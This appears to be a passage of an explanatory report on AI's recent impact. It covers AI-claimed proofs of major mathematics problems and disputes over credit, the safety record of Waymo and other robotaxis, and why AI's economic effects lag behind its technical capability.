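| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Formally checked; the written proof is still under review |
| No zeta zeros with a real part above 7/8 | 6 October | Reviewed by experts |
| Rest of the October release | 6 October | Mixed: many formal proofs, other results only claimed |
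| Kakeya conjecture, on turning a needle in a small space, in all dimensions | 26 October | Claimed; OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
| First half of the Yang–Mills problem, on the mathematical basis of particle physics | 26 October | Formally checked; the written proof remains private |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Formally checked by several programs |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Claimed; the certificate covers only the original hypothesis |
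| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | 20 November | Claimed; data for a key step was missing at release |

For Yang–Mills, five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code states the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on methods from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, thinks ten mathematicians like the one who developed those methods would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He expects the second half of the problem, for which no such groundwork exists, to take much longer.

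Famous problems are solved too rarely to give a trend, so nobody can say how many years early these results came. Informal expectations varied: mathematicians told NPR that Navier–Stokes was the obvious next prize problem to be solved, whereas Keating never thought he would see even the weaker Riemann result in his lifetime. Going from a mistaken claim about Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 13 months is abrupt by the standards of mathematics. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because software can check an attempt without waiting for results from patients, laboratories or the weather. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models able to solve such problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.

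### Who made the discovery?

Companies disagree about whose name belongs on an AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI signs its recent papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while Google DeepMind names its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, states that credit and responsibility belong to people.

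A harder problem arises when researchers have discussed unpublished work with a model that later makes a similar discovery. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University raised this after the September Navier–Stokes announcement, because he and Alpöge had kept drafts on related equations in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

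On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, then narrowed them to 20, and that one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the new system does or whether it can edit genes.

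Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing its work, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for code and manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biologists had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that others had identified the enzyme itself and claims only the discovery of the pattern beside it.

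The overlap alone is weak evidence that Claude learned of the system from Mestre, since two groups searching for strange viral enzymes could easily find the same one. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data, so they have to trust the company's denial. Mestre may well have been first, even if Claude reached the result independently. Scientists usually settle priority by publication date, which works badly when someone's private notes pass through a possible competitor's servers.

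### What 41 million papers show

Examples like these come from the most visible laboratories. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, looked at 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Most of these used older machine learning or deep learning, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents. The study also left out mathematics and computer science.

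Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.4 years sooner. The researchers measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a vector, as search engines do with passages, and comparing how widely samples of papers spread out. AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than others. Researchers who built on the same AI paper also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

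The difference in output can't all be an effect of AI, because productive scientists probably adopt new tools sooner, as productive laboratories did with AlphaFold. Hao and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the gap persisted, but those scientists could still differ in funding, topic or drive. The study that compared AlphaFold 2 users with similar non-users found that users published only 2.5% more papers per researcher. It covered one tool and a shorter period, but its much smaller estimate suggests that much of the threefold gap reflects who chooses to use AI.

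The narrowing is easier to believe, because AI needs data and the study found AI papers concentrated where data is plentiful. But the comparison shows only that AI papers cluster more tightly than other papers, not that science as a whole has narrowed. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the rest could be as varied as ever. The measure may also exaggerate the clustering, since two papers on different subjects look more alike if both describe neural networks.

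## Why did self-driving cars arrive later than promised?

Between 2015 and 2020, several companies promised driverless cars within a few years, and they missed nearly all their dates. Deep learning had by then made software good at recognising objects on the road. But while a program looking for a proof can fail thousands of times in private before it succeeds, a driverless car has to complete practically every trip safely, among people who never agreed to the risk. It therefore has to handle rare situations, and these took much longer because engineers need millions of miles of driving to find them and many more to show that the cars can cope.

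### From laser pulses to the brake pedal

Most self-driving software splits the task into sensing, recognition, prediction, planning and control. All five mattered in a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five cars were queueing at a junction when a pupil got out of the last car and hurried across the road in front of it. A robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, was passing the queue at 17 miles an hour. It braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

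Waymo's cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that hits a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 billionths of a second. The software matches the sensor readings against a detailed stored map to work out where the car is. No sensor on the car can reliably detect a child behind a tall vehicle.

Recognition turns the readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist or a parked van, each with a position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object might go in the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with probabilities. Planning then picks a path and speed for the car. In simplified form, it looks for the plan $\tau$ with the lowest expected cost:

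$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \sum_i p_i \, C(\tau, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is one way events could unfold, $p_i$ is its probability, and $C$ measures how bad the plan's result would be in that case, including delay, discomfort and above all injury. A child running out may be very unlikely on any given street, but hitting one would be so bad that the plan should allow for the possibility near a school.

Control, the oldest and easiest part, carries out the plan through the steering, brakes and motor. With firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour and 2.1 metres from 12. A lower speed could therefore have helped even though better recognition could not have detected the girl before she appeared. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining whether the car was cautious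 enough for a school zone at drop-off time. Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour when it hit her and that an attentive person would have hit her at about 14, but the second figure comes from the company's own model.

### What was left after recognition

The networks that won the ImageNet contest from 2012 onward were also good at finding cars and pedestrians in video. This removed an obstacle that had held up researchers for decades and made ordinary driving look nearly solved.

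An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. American crash investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each new label it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside marked crossings. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such failures, was looking at a phone.

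Engineers can fix a failure like this once they know about it, but there are a great many others. Suppose the software handles 1,000 kinds of odd situation badly, and each comes up once in 10 million miles. Together they cause a failure about every 10,000 miles. After engineers have fixed 100 of them, the car still fails about every 11,100 miles, an improvement passengers would hardly notice.

### Separate modules or one network

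Waymo's original design used separate modules for the steps above, with some hand-written rules. This lets engineers check whether a mistake happened because the software missed an object or predicted its path badly. They can also add firm rules, such as stopping at red lights. But each module passes on only what its designers thought the next one would need. For example, a list that records each object as a box with a speed may omit a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder. The maps also need constant updating.

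The alternative is to train one network to go straight from video to driving. The simplest version imitates people by minimising

$$L = \sum_t \big(a_t - f(v_t)\big)^2$$

where $v_t$ is the recent video at moment $t$, $a_t$ is what the human driver did with the steering and pedals, and $f$ is the network. Nobody has to label objects or write rules, and any car with cameras can supply examples.

A network trained to imitate drivers can average their choices, much as weather models can blur forecasts by averaging possible outcomes. If half the drivers in the training data steered a metre left around a box in the road and half steered a metre right, squared error is lowest for a car that drives straight into the box. Developers can avoid this by having the network choose among several possible paths. Drift is a harder problem. Good drivers rarely wander towards the kerb, so their videos contain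 few examples of getting back, and a small steering error can take the car into situations that are rare in the training data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia added images from off-centre cameras to imitate a car that had drifted. Their car steered itself for about 98% of a typical local trip, which was impressive for a small network but not nearly reliable enough for a driverless taxi.

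Tesla, which relies on cameras without lidar, moved its driving software to this approach in early 2024. The distinction has since blurred, because Waymo also uses large networks that span several of the old modules. Waymo has far more driverless miles than Tesla, but this is weak evidence that its design is better, because Waymo started years earlier. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also used maps and lidar, and it failed.

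### The promises of 2015 to 2020

| Date | Promise | By that date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, wants his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence at 16 | Driverless rides for the public in part of the Phoenix area, from October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | None; Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
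| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| November 2017 | General Motors: robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | Cruise postponed its launch and first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
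| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production from 2020, enough for a million trips a day | Public service in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco in 2022 |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None; the first paid rides came in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the car |

Competition for investors and engineers gave these companies reason to sound confident, but an observer with nothing to gain could have made the same mistake after riding in a prototype. In its first report to California's motor vehicle department, covering late 2014 and most of 2015, Google said test drivers had to take over 341 times in about 424,000 miles, or once every 1,244 miles. At that rate, a 20-mile demonstration had a 98% chance of finishing without a takeover. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove at least 3.5 million miles a week without anyone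 at the wheel, a distance over which the 2015 software would have required about 2,800 takeovers.

Cruise expanded before its cars were ready. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco had significantly more crashes per million miles than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's had fewer. The comparison covers only about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and it includes minor bumps.

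On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, which is the right response to most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

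### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving it would take to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless car had exactly this rate, $F$, its chance of covering $n$ miles without a death would be $(1-F)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the car does no worse, $n$ must be large enough for that chance to be only 5%:

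$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 0.0000000109)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Human drivers would, on average, be involved in three deaths over about 275 million miles, so a self-driving fleet that drove this far without a death would be unlikely to have done so by luck. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

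Showing that the car is safer takes even longer. The table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing a lower death rate with 95% confidence. The last row uses Kalra and Paddock's formula and is rough because it involves only a handful of deaths.

| True improvement on human drivers | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 50% | about 1.1 billion |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a difference in injury rates takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) similarly reports that the company's 6.1 million test miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes, but that serious crashes were too rare.

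The last improvements come slowly because engineers have fewer failures to learn from. The same 100 cars cover about 60,000 miles a day. If the software fails every 1,000 miles, engineers have 60 new failures to study each day. At one failure per million miles, they wait 17 days for each, and at one per 100 million miles, they wait four and a half years. Simulation helps, but only with situations somebody has thought of. Every software update also weakens the earlier evidence, because those miles tested a slightly different version of the software.

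Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo instead started small and collected much of the evidence while carrying paying passengers, an approach close to the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended.

### Where robotaxis drive now

Waymo provided 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities by spring 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Rides doubled about every seven months, with a fleet of only around 3,000 cars. The September openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would give 26 million a year, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times as many.

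California has the most detailed records. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, but a fleet that drives this much without passengers adds to traffic even if it reduces crashes.

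Tesla is far behind Waymo in driverless operation. In June 2026 it had roughly 50 cars in Austin, against more than 250 for Waymo, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports that Tesla's fleet had passed a million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, and that its cars in the San Francisco area still carried a safety monitor. On the same day, Tesla opened rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA was in contact with the company about the rollout, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026).

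Tesla said its driverless cars had had no notable incidents up to July. But human drivers on the Austin streets where Waymo operates have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so even an average human would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, close to Waymo's number at the time. Pony.ai and WeRide also charge for rides. None of the three has published a crash comparison as detailed as Waymo's, so the ride counts are good evidence of adoption but not of safety.

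### The school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop signs and flashes its red lights. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had installed the fix. The fix was clearly incomplete, though it may have helped, since Waymo was also driving many more miles by then. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

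Human error caused one incident. Land Line reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Remote staff are meant to deal with situations that are ambiguous to the software, so their mistakes also limit how safe the service can be.

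### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's own researchers published the first peer-reviewed comparison of this kind. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) studied 7.1 million driverless miles and reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They later extended the work to 56.7 million miles. Waymo now updates the figures on its website using the same basic method, though journals have not reviewed each update.

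The human crash rate is the number of police-reported crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same cities, divided by the miles those vehicles drove, leaving out freeways. It is weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most, and the injury rate is raised because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's rate includes every qualifying crash, regardless of fault. The table gives crashes per million miles, based on 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

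| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The biggest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because a robotaxi can do little about a driver who hits it from behind.

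The human benchmark is the easiest part to dispute. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differ. The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not suit these cities. Without it, the overall human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The claim is therefore limited to such roads.

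Human drivers also have older cars on average, and some are drunk. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims to account for the difference in cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over the study's 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Including drunk drivers is fair if the question is what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but the comparison doesn't show that robotaxis are safer than a sober, attentive person.

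The best answer to doubts about studies written by the company itself comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers went through the crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement, but even if the researchers had missed as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's crash rate would still be 36% lower than that of human drivers.

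IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, the city where Waymo's method shows the largest fall in injuries. In Austin it found 4% more, but the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on mileage data, which Waymo discloses voluntarily and other companies don't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, so it doesn't need mileage. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but its results agree with Waymo's on junctions.

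There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. There is much less evidence about driving on freeways or in snow, or about other companies' cars.

### A breakthrough or a threshold?

A machine translation with a few mistakes still saves a translator time, but a self-driving taxi that needs help every thousand miles, or even every ten thousand, still needs a driver, so it saves nothing. Reliability can therefore improve gradually for years with almost no commercial result, until a company can remove the driver.

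A breakthrough would make the failure rate fall suddenly, whereas steady improvement would lower it gradually over the years before the service launched. California's reports contain the longest record of this rate for Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per takeover by the test driver | 1,244 | 5,128 | 5,596 | about 11,000 | 13,219 | 29,945 |

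The distance cars drove between human takeovers rose 24-fold over five years, doubling about every 13 months on average. The largest single increase came four years before the public could ride without a driver. The yearly changes are unreliable because companies decide which takeovers count and which roads to test on, but the five-year rise is harder to dismiss, and it looks like steady improvement.

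The crash figures support the same conclusion. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% lower than that of human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023, and 82% lower over 271.3 million miles. Its cars already had this advantage before weekly rides grew tenfold, so the growth since 2024 is mainly wider adoption of an existing capability. However, maintaining that rate in unfamiliar cities is also an improvement, which the average doesn't show.

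The speed of Waymo's expansion is the best argument for a more recent breakthrough. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then added seven cities in about a year. Newer networks may have made the software much better at handling unfamiliar places, or Waymo may just have had more money and confidence. The number of local test miles Waymo needed in each city before removing safety drivers would help settle this. A sharp drop in that number after a particular software change would indicate a real jump.

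Tesla is another test. If a single network using only cameras matched Waymo's safety within a year or two of going driverless, the new method would have made a large difference. Tesla would need about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury just to show it is no worse than the average American driver, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

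## Why do economic effects lag behind capability?

Deep learning reached users in some fields almost as soon as it worked, but in others it still hasn't changed much a decade later. The table gives dates for three events in each of the main fields covered so far. The last column shows when an effect appeared in the data, which can be years before researchers published it.

| Field | Technical advance | Wide use | First measured consequence |
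|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2014: neural translation with attention | 2016–17: Google Translate switches over | 2016–17: fewer freelance translation jobs |
| General assistants | 2020: GPT-3 | 2023: ChatGPT's first full year | Disputed: weaker hiring of young workers since 2022 |
| AI answers in search | 2023: Bing's written answers | 2024: a billion people a month see Google's | 2024: fewer visits to Wikipedia |
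| Protein structure | 2020: AlphaFold 2 | 2021: free code and database | 2021–24: more basic research on newly predicted proteins |
| Medical scans | 2016: network matches eye specialists | Partial, in some screening programmes | 2021–22: more cancers found in a Swedish trial |
| Weather | 2022: GraphCast | 2025: official European forecasts | None found |
| Driving | 2012: networks recognise objects well | Not yet: robotaxis in 14 American cities | By 2023: fewer injury crashes per mile in Waymo's cars |

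In the first four rows, wide use came within about three years of the advance. These tools ran on computers and phones that people already had, and one company controlled the search page. Where researchers agree on an effect, it appeared at about the same time as wide use.

Most of these effects, such as those on clicks, freelance jobs and cancers found, follow closely from using the software. Nobody has yet shown that AI-read scans lengthen lives, that AlphaFold has led to an approved drug, or that learned forecasts improve harvests. The delay seems to grow with the number of steps between what the software produces and what people ultimately want from it.

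Choosing the dates involves some judgement. Counting from Waymo's first public driverless rides in 2020 would shorten the delay in driving by eight years. The table also includes only effects that somebody found a way to measure. Google made this unusually easy for translation by switching languages to neural translation at different times.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

A new technology often raises productivity only after its users have reorganised their work around it. The usual example is the electric motor, whose history Paul David tells in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had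 its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building. Electricity supplied less than 5% of American factories' mechanical power around 1900 and about half by 1920. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, argues that productivity statistics first understate the progress from a new technology and then overstate it. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around a new tool. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm now owns something valuable that its accounts leave out. If the redesign lifts output to 115 units the next year, measured productivity rises by 28%, but the real gain since the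 start is 15%. The three economists estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures once they counted this kind of hidden investment in computers and software.

The J-curve can make a gradual improvement look sudden in economic data. But it is a weak reason to excuse any particular disappointing result, because a failed project also starts with costs and no extra output.

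### Reliability, rules and liability

Even rare mistakes delay economic effects. Suppose a tool takes one minute to write a report that would take a person 30 minutes. If 5% of the reports contain a serious error and nobody knows which, someone has to check them all. If checking each report takes 20 minutes, the tool saves nine minutes per report, and the person still has to be there. Driverless taxis are an extreme case, because they save no labour until the company can remove the driver.

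Test results can also exaggerate how reliable a system will be. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, offered a tool to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 27,700 patients at a Michigan hospital. The tool missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. It used a fairly simple statistical model. According to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, many working systems still use decades-old statistical methods.

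Law can delay adoption even when a system is reliable enough, as American insurers' payment rules for reading scans do. Doctors also have to consider malpractice liability and professional codes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

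Legal barriers can last for decades, but a government or insurer can remove one in a single decision. If the software is already good enough by then, its effects could arrive quickly without any jump in capability.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Most work has steps that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share $s$ of a process $f$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

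$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/f}$$

If AI does half of a ten-hour job ten times faster, that half shrinks from five hours to half an hour, but the other half still takes five hours. The whole job then takes 5.5 hours, so it is about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
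|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Drug development is near the top of the table, or above it. By Insilico's figures, AI cuts the time needed to design a molecule from roughly three years to one, but trials and approval still take another ten and a half. The path from first design to patient becomes about 1.2 times faster, not counting the laboratory and animal tests in between.

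The right-hand column grows slowly at first and then very fast. When AI's share of the work goes from 50% to 80%, the limit rises from 2 to 5, but when it goes from 95% to 99%, the limit rises from 20 to 100. If AI steadily takes over one step after another, most of the gain comes with the last few steps. This is a reason not to assume that small effects today mean small effects later. But the last steps may also be the hardest, such as waiting to see whether a patient recovers.

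### More code, but few more programs

Software is a good place to look for this bottleneck because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

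| What developers produced | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers explain the difference with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If code $C$ and human effort $H$ matter equally (an assumption made here for illustration), finished output is

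$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release.

The effect shrinks again when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit.

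*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, reaching the target in the tenth month. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with practice. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46, though some of their other methods gave a smaller and less certain figure.

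The extra code doubled the reviewers' load, and the company responded largely by automating reviews. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, but code can be hard to maintain without needing to be undone. The company placed no limit on spending, so most firms would probably see smaller gains.

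### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau produces the main official measure of AI adoption by asking firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and about 9% of firms said yes in the middle of that year. In November the bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and about 18% said yes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption had been growing by 68% a year under the old wording. At that rate, 9% would have become about 11% by November, so most of the apparent doubling came from the new question.

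With the wording fixed, the share reached 22% by July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That was an increase of about a fifth in eight months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper based on answers from around the turn of the year, had already found that firms' plans implied 22% within six months. Similar plans at the start of 2025 also proved accurate, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

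Most American firms are tiny, so a count of firms understates how many people work where AI is in use. Weighting by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. Surveys of individuals give even higher numbers, and Allen puts the use of generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025. Employees can use ChatGPT without their firm knowing, and a firm can answer yes when only one employee uses AI. We can learn little from these surveys about how deeply AI has changed the work.

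In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before. This could be the early part of a J-curve, with the gains still to come, or it could mean that many of these projects are unprofitable.

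Few employers say they have replaced workers with AI. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of those using AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Only 9% of the employers making cuts called AI the main reason, or about 1% of employers using AI. Growing firms may be more likely to buy new tools, so the survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

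### Young workers and the remote-work problem

If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the effect would appear among young workers before it appeared in total employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this effect in the payroll records of millions of Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. The exposed group was therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the young workers' losses came mainly from reduced hiring.

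The researchers call these patterns descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work as the main cause of the fall in the junior share of new hires. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners who work from home, so firms with remote staff have reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI. Software developers, for example, rank high on both measures, and electricians rank low. Researchers who look only at AI could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries.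 When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared.

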